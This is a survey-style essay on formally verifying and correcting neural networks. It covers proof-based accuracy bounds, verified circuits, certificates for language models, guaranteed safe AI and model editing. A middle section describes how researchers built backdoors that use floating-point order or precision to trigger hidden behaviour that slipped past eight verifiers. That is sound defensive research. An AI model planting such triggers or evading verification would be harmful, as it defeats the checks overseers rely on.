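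Averaging reduces some of this pessimism and accounts for the difference between the third and fourth rows. Suppose the network's margin in favour of the right answer is f + g, where both parts depend on the last number. For one last number, f is 10 and g is 0, and for another the values are reversed. The margin is 10 in both cases, but the lowest value of each part is 0, so a proof that treats the parts separately guarantees only a margin of 0. Moving the average of g for each last number into f beforehand raises the guaranteed margin to 10.

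These theorems bound the network's accuracy on its task, not its agreement with an extracted description. The description guides the proof, so a mistaken description can weaken the bound but cannot make it false. The bound can therefore serve as a test of the description, because a convincing description that leads only to a useless bound has probably missed something. Among proofs of the same type, Gross and colleagues found tighter bounds for networks whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely.

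### Errors that nobody can explain

The bounds became much worse when Gross and colleagues tried to simplify the attention calculation further. The calculation multiplies several matrices, and replacing their product with a simpler matrix causes only a small error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would have saved more computation, and each of those errors was also small. But nobody could explain why the errors did not reinforce one another, so the proof had to assume that they did. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error and gave no useful guarantee of accuracy.

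If each of ten successive steps can inflate a quantity by 10 percent, the result may be about 2.6 times the correct value. In practice, some steps may inflate the quantity and others reduce it, so the errors nearly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors in a network stay small. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic guarantees about typical cases. These might be enough for ordinary mistakes but would protect much less against an adversary who looks for the worst case.

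They also repeated some of the work on 604 networks trained on sequences of other lengths, but these were also toy models, without the other main component of a transformer layer, which processes each token separately. They could run every case only for sequences of up to four numbers. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible texts of ten tokens. Proofs about such models would have to be compact, and would need far more understanding than anyone has.

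### Circuits that match across a region

Another approach is to prove that part of a network behaves like the whole. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for circuits in image classifiers. They choose a region Z that contains some images and all small variations of them, and require that for every input z in the region

‖f_C(z) − f_N(z)‖ ≤ δ

where f_C is the circuit's output, f_N is the network's, and δ is the largest difference allowed. To test this, they join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input, then ask a verifier whether the outputs can ever differ by more than δ. They start with the whole network and remove one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove the match.

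They compared these circuits with circuits that the same procedure found by testing sample inputs. The networks were small classifiers from standard verification benchmarks, and the components were single neurons for handwritten digits and filters for the rest.

| Task | Components, sampled circuit | Components, proved circuit | Sampled circuits that match throughout the region | Time per proved circuit |
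|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits match throughout the region, usually with only one to three extra components. In every task, more than half of the sampled circuits fail somewhere in the region, which is a strong reason to doubt circuits tested on only a few prompts. However, each proof took minutes for a small classifier, while sampling took less than a second. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

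Hadad and colleagues proved a second kind of guarantee, about the parts outside the circuit. They require the circuit to work for every combination of values that inputs in the region could produce in those parts, instead of setting the parts to zero or to their average. Only 33 to 63 percent of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed this test.

A circuit proved to match a network may not be the only explanation of it. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, a network outputs 1 if an odd number of its six components are 1, and this output always equals its second input, x2. One component equals x2, so it is a complete circuit by itself. But two other components, one equal to x1 and one that detects whether x1 and x2 differ, together also give x2. Both circuits match the network exactly, and neither has a component that can be removed. So a proof that a circuit matches the network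 doesn't resolve the problem of multiple explanations that Méloux and colleagues found, or establish what the circuit's components mean.

### Certificates for language models

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) attaches certificates to parts of much larger networks: GPT-2 small, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B. In these experiments, an "extracted" block, meaning one transformer layer, is a copy of the original weights in a simpler format that a short program runs. The copy's output can differ from the original's only because of numerical details in how the two programs calculate. Copying the weights this way makes the calculation easier to inspect but doesn't reveal a rule or a concept.

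The certificate is a file that records the prompts, the errors, the thresholds and a cryptographic hash of the weights, which changes if anyone alters the weights. Anyone with the files can repeat the measurements. A block typically counts as certified if its output is within 0.01 of the original for at least 94 percent of tokens, and if the tokens on which the model's loss hardly changes account for at least 90 percent of the total loss. "Certified" therefore means that a block met these thresholds when measured, and only a few of the claims are proved.

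| Claim | Evidence | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| If every block's error is bounded and no block magnifies differences too much, the whole model's error is bounded | Proof in Lean | Every input that meets these conditions |
| Parts of five TinyLlama blocks magnify differences by at most a stated factor | Verifier | A small region of activations |
| Copied TinyLlama blocks match the originals | Measurement | 4 short prompts and 10 harder ones, 341 tokens in all |
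| TinyLlama made entirely of copied blocks predicts text as well as the original | Measurement | The 10 harder prompts |
| The first GPT-2 block matches | Measurement | 2 prompts |
| Three Llama-3.2-3B blocks match | Measurement | The same prompts as TinyLlama |

The theorem in the first row gives the bound

total error ≤ Σ_i ε_i × L_(i+1) × L_(i+2) × … × L_n

where ε_i is the largest error that block *i* introduces, L_j is the most by which block *j* can magnify a difference in its input, and *n* is the last block. With three blocks that each introduce an error of 0.01 and can double a difference, the total is at most 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.07.

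The magnification bounds for the five TinyLlama blocks that Andric examined range from about 160,000 to 600,000. If all 22 blocks had bounds at the lower end, an error of 0.002 in the first block could in theory grow to more than 10^100, but the largest error measured in a partly copied model was about 2.13. As with Gross and colleagues' matrices, multiplying the worst cases gives a bound far above the real errors. The theorem also requires each ε_i to hold for every input, but Andric measured it on only a few prompts.

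Andric acknowledges these limits and describes the certificates as empirical summaries. The certificates could still help an auditor confirm that a company has not changed the weights or misreported a test, but they do not guarantee how the model will respond to future prompts.

### The network that actually runs

Even a valid proof may describe a slightly different network from the one in use. Verifiers usually model networks using exact real numbers, whereas computers round, so their results can depend on the order of operations. In the common double-precision format, calculating 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right gives 0, because the format cannot represent 2^53 + 1, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. The order in which a computer adds up a unit's inputs can depend on its processor, its software and how many inputs the network processes at once.

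In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) had already used rounding errors to show that two verifiers were unsound. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that exploit differences between computers. They added a unit whose weights work like the sum above, so its output depends on the order or precision of the calculation, and used that output to switch on a hidden behaviour. On the same type of graphics processor, one of their digit classifiers was right 98.11 percent of the time when it processed ten images together and 0.11 percent when it processed them one at a time.

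Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, and none caught every backdoor. All eight missed the backdoor that detects precision and the hardest of the three that detect the order of addition, although the latter never switched on in the environments tested. Hadad and colleagues' proofs have the same weakness because they use a verifier from one of the families that failed.

Someone had to plant these backdoors, and an accidental failure on this scale seems unlikely. But Szász and colleagues cite evidence that changing the order of operations alone can change a network's answer on some inputs. They think a practical solution will require strong assumptions about the computer, such as a fixed precision and a fixed order of operations that the verifier follows exactly.

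Another solution is to choose weights that never cause rounding. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) use the fact that single-precision arithmetic represents every whole number up to 2^24 exactly. If a unit's inputs, weights and bias are whole numbers, and the sizes of all the terms add up to no more than 2^24, adding the terms in any order gives the same result. The same holds for suitable binary fractions. Using this and a separate error bound for other weights, they proved that 12 of 15 small networks are exact as they run in single precision. One network checks the final digit of a 16-digit card number, and its proof covers all 10^16 possible numbers by tracking 145 intermediate states instead of listing them.

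A language model had written these networks from plain-language specifications, so there was nothing to extract. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program is simpler if one needs only the rule. Training seldom produces such convenient weights. However, the proofs define unusually precisely where each network is correct. A network that finds shortest paths is exact up to a distance of 4,096 and outputs 4,096 for anything longer. Another returns the right weekday for every date from 1600 to 2399, but outside that range it returns a weekday that may be wrong, without warning.

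### What the specification leaves out

A proof covers only what somebody wrote down. In one of Komendantskaya's examples, a network controls the brakes of a car that follows another. Let *p* be the gap between them, *v* the speed at which it is closing, and *B* the braking rate. The following car needs *p* to be more than *v*²/(2*B*), which is 25 metres if *v* is 20 metres per second and *B* is 8 metres per second squared.

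The proof has three parts. The first shows that the network brakes at least at rate *B* whenever the gap is larger than this. The second shows that the property still holds after the conversion between sensor readings and the rescaled numbers the network uses. The third shows that a car with such a controller never hits the one in front.

This assumes that the front car keeps a constant speed. If it brakes suddenly, or if ice prevents the following car from braking at rate *B*, the cars can collide even though the theorem is true. Engineers can add these possibilities to the specification, but they have to think of them first. For a language model that gives advice to millions of people, nobody knows how to write the equivalent of *p*, *v* and *B*.

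### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of approaches that would make such assumptions explicit. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The result should be a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

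Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that the world model is unattainable because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Dickson adds that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says that proposals to model biology would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

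Dickson also wrote that most supporters expect proofs of a zero failure rate. Agustín Martinez Suñe replied that this misrepresents the proposal, because the specification can include probabilities of harm and the aim is a quantifiable limit. The reply is fair, but it does not address the objection about the world model. A proof that the chance of an accident is below one in a million is only as reliable as the probabilities in the model, which someone has to justify.

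A better answer to Dickson is that the world model can be incomplete if its errors are on the safe side. In the braking example, engineers can assume that the car in front may brake as hard as any car can, and require a longer gap, without predicting what its driver will do. But a model conservative enough to cover everything may rule out every useful action. One critic, commenting on Nora Ammann's post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, called it "risible" to claim that safe approximations could be tight enough to be useful.

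Ammann's post presents the approach as suited to AI systems that may be too dangerous to interact with directly because they could exploit human psychology. In another comment on the post, a reader asks how anyone would build a cautious model of human psychology, or specify that a system must not exploit it. This objection seems very strong for a system that talks to people. It is weaker for one that controls a power grid or designs a chip, where the possible actions are limited and the system doesn't need to persuade anyone. The reader also asks how much economically valuable work would remain if AI were restricted to tasks that people can formally verify. This is a reasonable question because the proposal has to compete with unrestricted systems.

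Monitoring a system while it runs can be useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on a world model and monitoring can reveal that the world no longer matches that model, for example when the road turns icy. The critic who used the word "risible" therefore went too far in adding that plans for such monitoring would be pointless if people really had a guarantee.

There is more agreement about software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to develop formally verified programs, but says this is no substitute for AI safety work. Another commenter considers most of the guaranteed safe AI programme premature but thinks AI could already help improve software security. A world model is also easiest to write for software, because engineers designed the processor and documented what its instructions do.

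## Putting extracted knowledge to use

A proof about a network, or a rule that exposes a fault in it, improves something only when someone acts on it. Engineers can use an extracted description to change the network, which depends mainly on correctability. Other people can learn from the description or use it to decide when to follow the network's advice, and both of these uses depend mainly on comprehensibility.

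### The neurosymbolic cycle

d'Avila Garcez wants developers to extract knowledge repeatedly during training, in what he calls the neurosymbolic cycle:

1. *Extract.* Train a network for a while, then extract a description of what some part of it has learned.
2. *Reason.* Suppose the description includes the rule "if A then B", where A and B stand for activity in two groups of units. One can ask whether B ever occurs without A, or what minimal change to A would bring the probability of B below one half.
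3. *Correct.* Experts delete rules they reject and add rules they know to be right.
4. *Put the knowledge back.* Engineers change the network's weights, its architecture or its loss.
5. *Train again* on more data, and return to the first step.

The three options in step 4 differ in how reliably they enforce a correction. KBANN turns rules into starting weights, which later training can overwrite. A new architecture can leave out the units that carried unwanted information. An extra term in the loss penalises the network for breaking a rule, but the network may still break it if a better fit to the data outweighs the penalty. d'Avila Garcez hopes that repeated cycles will bring the network closer to the real world, but adds that "there are no guarantees". Checking whether a correction has lasted requires a second extraction.

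### A doctor edits the rules

The most complete trial of the cycle concerns pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. In *Closing the Neural-Symbolic Cycle*, Ngan, Phelan and colleagues (2023) trained a convolutional network to detect it in chest X-rays, using 400 images for training and 80 for validation. They then used ERIC to extract a decision tree that branches on whether particular filters are on or off. They labelled each filter with the anatomical region where it was most active, using a second network that located nine such regions.

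The tree used five of the network's 512 filters. Two responded to the outline of the heart and the upper part of the central chest, where fluid can plausibly change the image. Two others responded to the right collarbone, and the fifth matched no region. A doctor removed these last three and added filters for the left and right hilum, where blood vessels and airways enter each lung. The results are in *From explanation to intervention* (Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, 2024) and *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Distillation into Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ngan, Phelan and colleagues, 2024).

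| | Network | Extracted tree | Tree after the doctor's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, training images | 96.2% | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Fidelity, training images | – | 98.2% | 97.0% |
| Effusions detected | 95.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Healthy images cleared | 97.5% | 96.0% | 96.5% |
| Accuracy, validation images | 92.5% | 92.5% | 93.8% |

The improvement on validation images was only one image out of 80, so the changes neither visibly harmed nor clearly helped performance. Fidelity fell by about five images out of 400, as expected, since the doctor had changed the description while the network stayed the same. The new tree shows how the network's filters could support a medically sensible diagnosis, but the network may still have been using the collarbone.

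High fidelity cannot show which filters the network relies on, because many filters carry similar information. Replacing the heart filter with another filter for the same region gave a fidelity of 96.8 percent. In earlier work, the network kept its accuracy when 60 to 70 percent of its filters were switched off at random.

Deciding what was medically relevant also depended on one doctor and on automatic labels. Ngan and colleagues grouped the collarbones with the costophrenic angles, the lower outer corners of the lungs, as less relevant regions. With only the filters for these regions, the network was 54.8 percent accurate, close to chance. Yet a blunted costophrenic angle is a textbook sign of pleural effusion. The labelling network performed worse in these corners, so it may have mislabelled the filters, or the classifier may never have learned the sign. Either way, an expert who edits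 rules can choose only from what the network has learned and the method has labelled.

### Putting the doctor's rules back

To carry the correction over, Ngan and colleagues trained a new "student" network to imitate the edited tree. It reached 93.8 percent on the validation images, the same as the tree. Some of the 2023 students also had a bottleneck, a layer with as few as four filters through which all information has to pass. But a student that copies a teacher's answers can base them on different evidence, so in 2024 Ngan and colleagues kept a four-filter bottleneck and added a second term to the loss:

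loss = β × L_output + γ × L_filter

Here L_output measures how much the student's answers differ from the teacher's, and L_filter decreases as the four filters' activations grow more similar to those of the filters the doctor approved. The weights β and γ set the balance.

They compared this student with one trained on answers alone. Both were 94.0 percent accurate on the training images and had a fidelity of 99.3 percent. But on the validation images, the student trained on answers alone scored 87.5 percent and the other 92.5 percent, a difference of four images. The sample is small, but the result suggests that students with equally good fidelity on familiar cases can still differ in ways that matter on new ones.

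Ngan and colleagues then extracted rules from the better student. These rules differed from the doctor's and relied mainly on the heart and upper chest, the two regions the original tree had used. The loss did not require the student to combine its filters as the doctor had. The deletions probably carried over well, because the bottleneck left little room for a collarbone filter, but the additions had less effect.

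The main medical reason to stop a network from relying on the collarbone is that it might otherwise fail on patients or imaging machines unlike those in its training data. In 2023 Ngan and colleagues had not yet tested the student on such data, and the 2024 experiments used images from the same collection. These experiments therefore showed that this kind of correction takes little effort, but not that it makes the network safer to use.

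### Teaching a network about an extinct zebra

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2024), in *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment*, changed the loss of an existing network instead of training a student model. They took GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and trained linear probes for concepts such as stripes and the horse family, using 150 example images and 150 counterexamples for each concept. They then combined the probes into logical statements with degrees of truth from 0 to 1. The rule "anything striped in the horse family is a zebra" scored 0.98 over 3,000 images.

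This rule caused the network to label a quagga, an extinct animal with brown stripes, as a zebra. For the case where a user disagrees with this label, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez added probes for "black and white" and "colourful", and a rule that striped members of the horse family are not zebras if they are not black and white. The new rule scored 0.09 before retraining and 0.94 after five training iterations. By then, the network's score for calling the quagga a zebra was 0.08.

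The rule's score alone would be weak evidence of success, because a network can satisfy an if-then rule in an unwanted way. In one common system, if A is true to degree *a* and B to degree *b*, "if A then B" has the truth value

1 − a + ab

With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, this is 0.19. Training can raise it by increasing *b*, as intended, but lowering *a* to 0.1 would also raise it, to 0.91. The network would then satisfy the rule about striped horses by no longer detecting stripes. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez checked for this in the quagga's case, and the network still recognised a striped member of the horse family with a score of 0.97. They did not report whether it still recognised ordinary zebras, or how its accuracy on other categories changed.

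Their earlier work on fairness, which they summarise in the same article, provides better evidence about side effects. They required classifiers to treat men and women in the same risk class alike on average. The classifiers met the fairness measures and kept their accuracy on data about income, credit and reoffending.

### Editing facts in language models

Researchers who edit language models have studied side effects more systematically. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, which changes a single fact by altering the weights of one layer. It treats the layer as a memory in which a matrix W turns a vector *k* for a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, into a vector *v* that carries facts about it. To move the tower from Paris to Rome, one needs weights that turn *k* into a new vector *v′*. A simplified version of the update is

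W′ = W + (v′ − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The update gives exactly *v′* for the Eiffel Tower, but for any other subject with vector *m*, it changes the output by (v′ − Wk) × (kᵀm)/(kᵀk). If the Louvre's vector overlaps with the tower's half as much as the tower's does with itself, the Louvre's output changes half as much as the tower's. This is why distributed representations make it hard to change one fact alone. ROME's full formula reduces this effect by taking account of the vectors that typically occur. A later method, AlphaEdit, removes the parts of the change that would affect a sample of other facts, but this protects only what the sample represents.

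An edit can also change too little. If a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its answers should also reflect that the tower is in Italy and that visitors from Paris need to travel to see it. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested such consequences in 2023 and found that editing methods often failed to produce them. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. In the same year, Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layer where a fact seemed to be stored, based on interventions on activations, did not predict which layer was best to edit. Knowing where a model stores a fact may therefore help little in correcting it.

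More realistic tests have lowered the reported success rates. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang and colleagues point out that earlier tests fed the model the correct answer word by word as it responded. When the model had to write the whole answer itself, the success rate fell from about 96 to 38.5 percent. The methods also failed badly when 1,000 edits were made one after another.

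Using features to steer a model has similar problems. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers found that strengthening a feature for awareness of gender bias also affected a model's age bias. AxBench, a 2025 comparison by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, found that plain prompting steered models better than any method that altered their internal representations, including sparse autoencoders.

Two results from 2026 are more encouraging. The driving policy that GPT-6 Astra repaired succeeded in every test run, though side effects are easy to notice in a small network with one task. When Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles on reflection, the change spread to its ordinary behaviour, as they had hoped. Side effects can be useful, but an engineer who cannot predict them must retest the whole model after each correction.

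### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

People may gain from extracted knowledge even if nobody changes the network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach grandmasters chess concepts from AlphaZero that people did not yet have. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, and it plays far better than any person.

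A 2023 version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, explains how they found the concepts. AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, they compared the network's activations along the continuation it preferred, z⁺, with those along a worse one, z⁻. They then looked for a direction *v* that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺_t ≥ v·z⁻_t at every step t

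The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries, and keeping it small leaves most entries at zero. The resulting direction represents something that AlphaZero's preferred plan has more of at each step. To find difficult ideas, the researchers used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

Most of these directions were useless for teaching. For each one, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right moves for that concept, trained it on example positions, and checked whether it improved on new ones. This test eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1 percent of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not explain them consistently better than human games did, which left about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

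The four grandmasters first solved puzzles based on a few of these concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the final stage than in the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each stage had only about a dozen puzzles per player, so the smallest gain represents a single puzzle.

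No comparison group solved the same puzzles without the lessons, or studied AlphaZero's moves in randomly chosen positions. The improvement could therefore have come from practice, easier puzzles in the last stage, or familiarity with AlphaZero's style. Schut and colleagues did test the artificial student on random positions, and it learned much less from them than from examples of a concept. This makes their interpretation more plausible, but grandmasters may learn quite differently than a network does.

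The grandmasters had to work out the general idea from examples, without a definition. In one example, most players would capture a pawn with a rook, while AlphaZero retreats its queen to prepare a regrouping on the other side of the board. No one checked whether the players' idea matched the direction in the network. The study is promising evidence that experts can learn from a network's internal representations, but it provides little evidence about whether a written description would be comprehensible.

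### Knowing when to disagree

People who rely on a network need to accept its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Their average accuracy can hide a failure to do this. Suppose a network is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an explanation persuades users to accept ten more of its answers, whether or not they are correct. They accept eight more correct answers and two more wrong ones. Their accuracy may well improve even though they catch fewer errors.

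Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. In their experiments on judging reviews and answering law-school admission questions, teams of people and AI did no better with explanations than without.

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested comprehensibility more directly the same year, with 3,800 participants who estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Some saw the formula, while others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a formula with two inputs were better at anticipating the model's predictions. But seeing the formula made people worse at noticing when the model was badly wrong, apparently because they had too much information to attend to. A misleading description cannot have caused this, because the explanation was the model itself and so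 had perfect fidelity.

A 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues is closer to Ngan and colleagues' setting. They asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure, using information that included chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. A good model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps of the areas it relied on. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps, so the heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm. Rules with named regions might make a bias easier to spot than heat maps do, but Ngan and colleagues did not compare the two.

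Also in 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance in difficult mazes when they made the system's answer easier to check. Tracing a highlighted path through a maze takes less effort than solving it. A short rule about a loan may help in the same way if the user has the applicant's records, but a rule about an obscure image filter gives the user nothing to check.

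### Two requirements in practice

An engineer can easily correct a description that runs in the network's place, such as a Python function for an attention head. If the network stays in use, retraining can transfer some corrections to it, but the engineer has to check the corrected cases, their consequences and behaviour that seems unrelated. None of the trials of the neurosymbolic cycle described here included all of these checks.

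The evidence on comprehensibility suggests judging a description by what people can do with it. Participants in the study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues understood the formula well enough to predict its output, so they would pass a test of whether people can follow a description. But they still failed to catch the formula's mistakes, which is what an overseer most needs to do. A useful test for a particular job would therefore include cases where the network is wrong and compare people who have the description with people who have only the network's answers.
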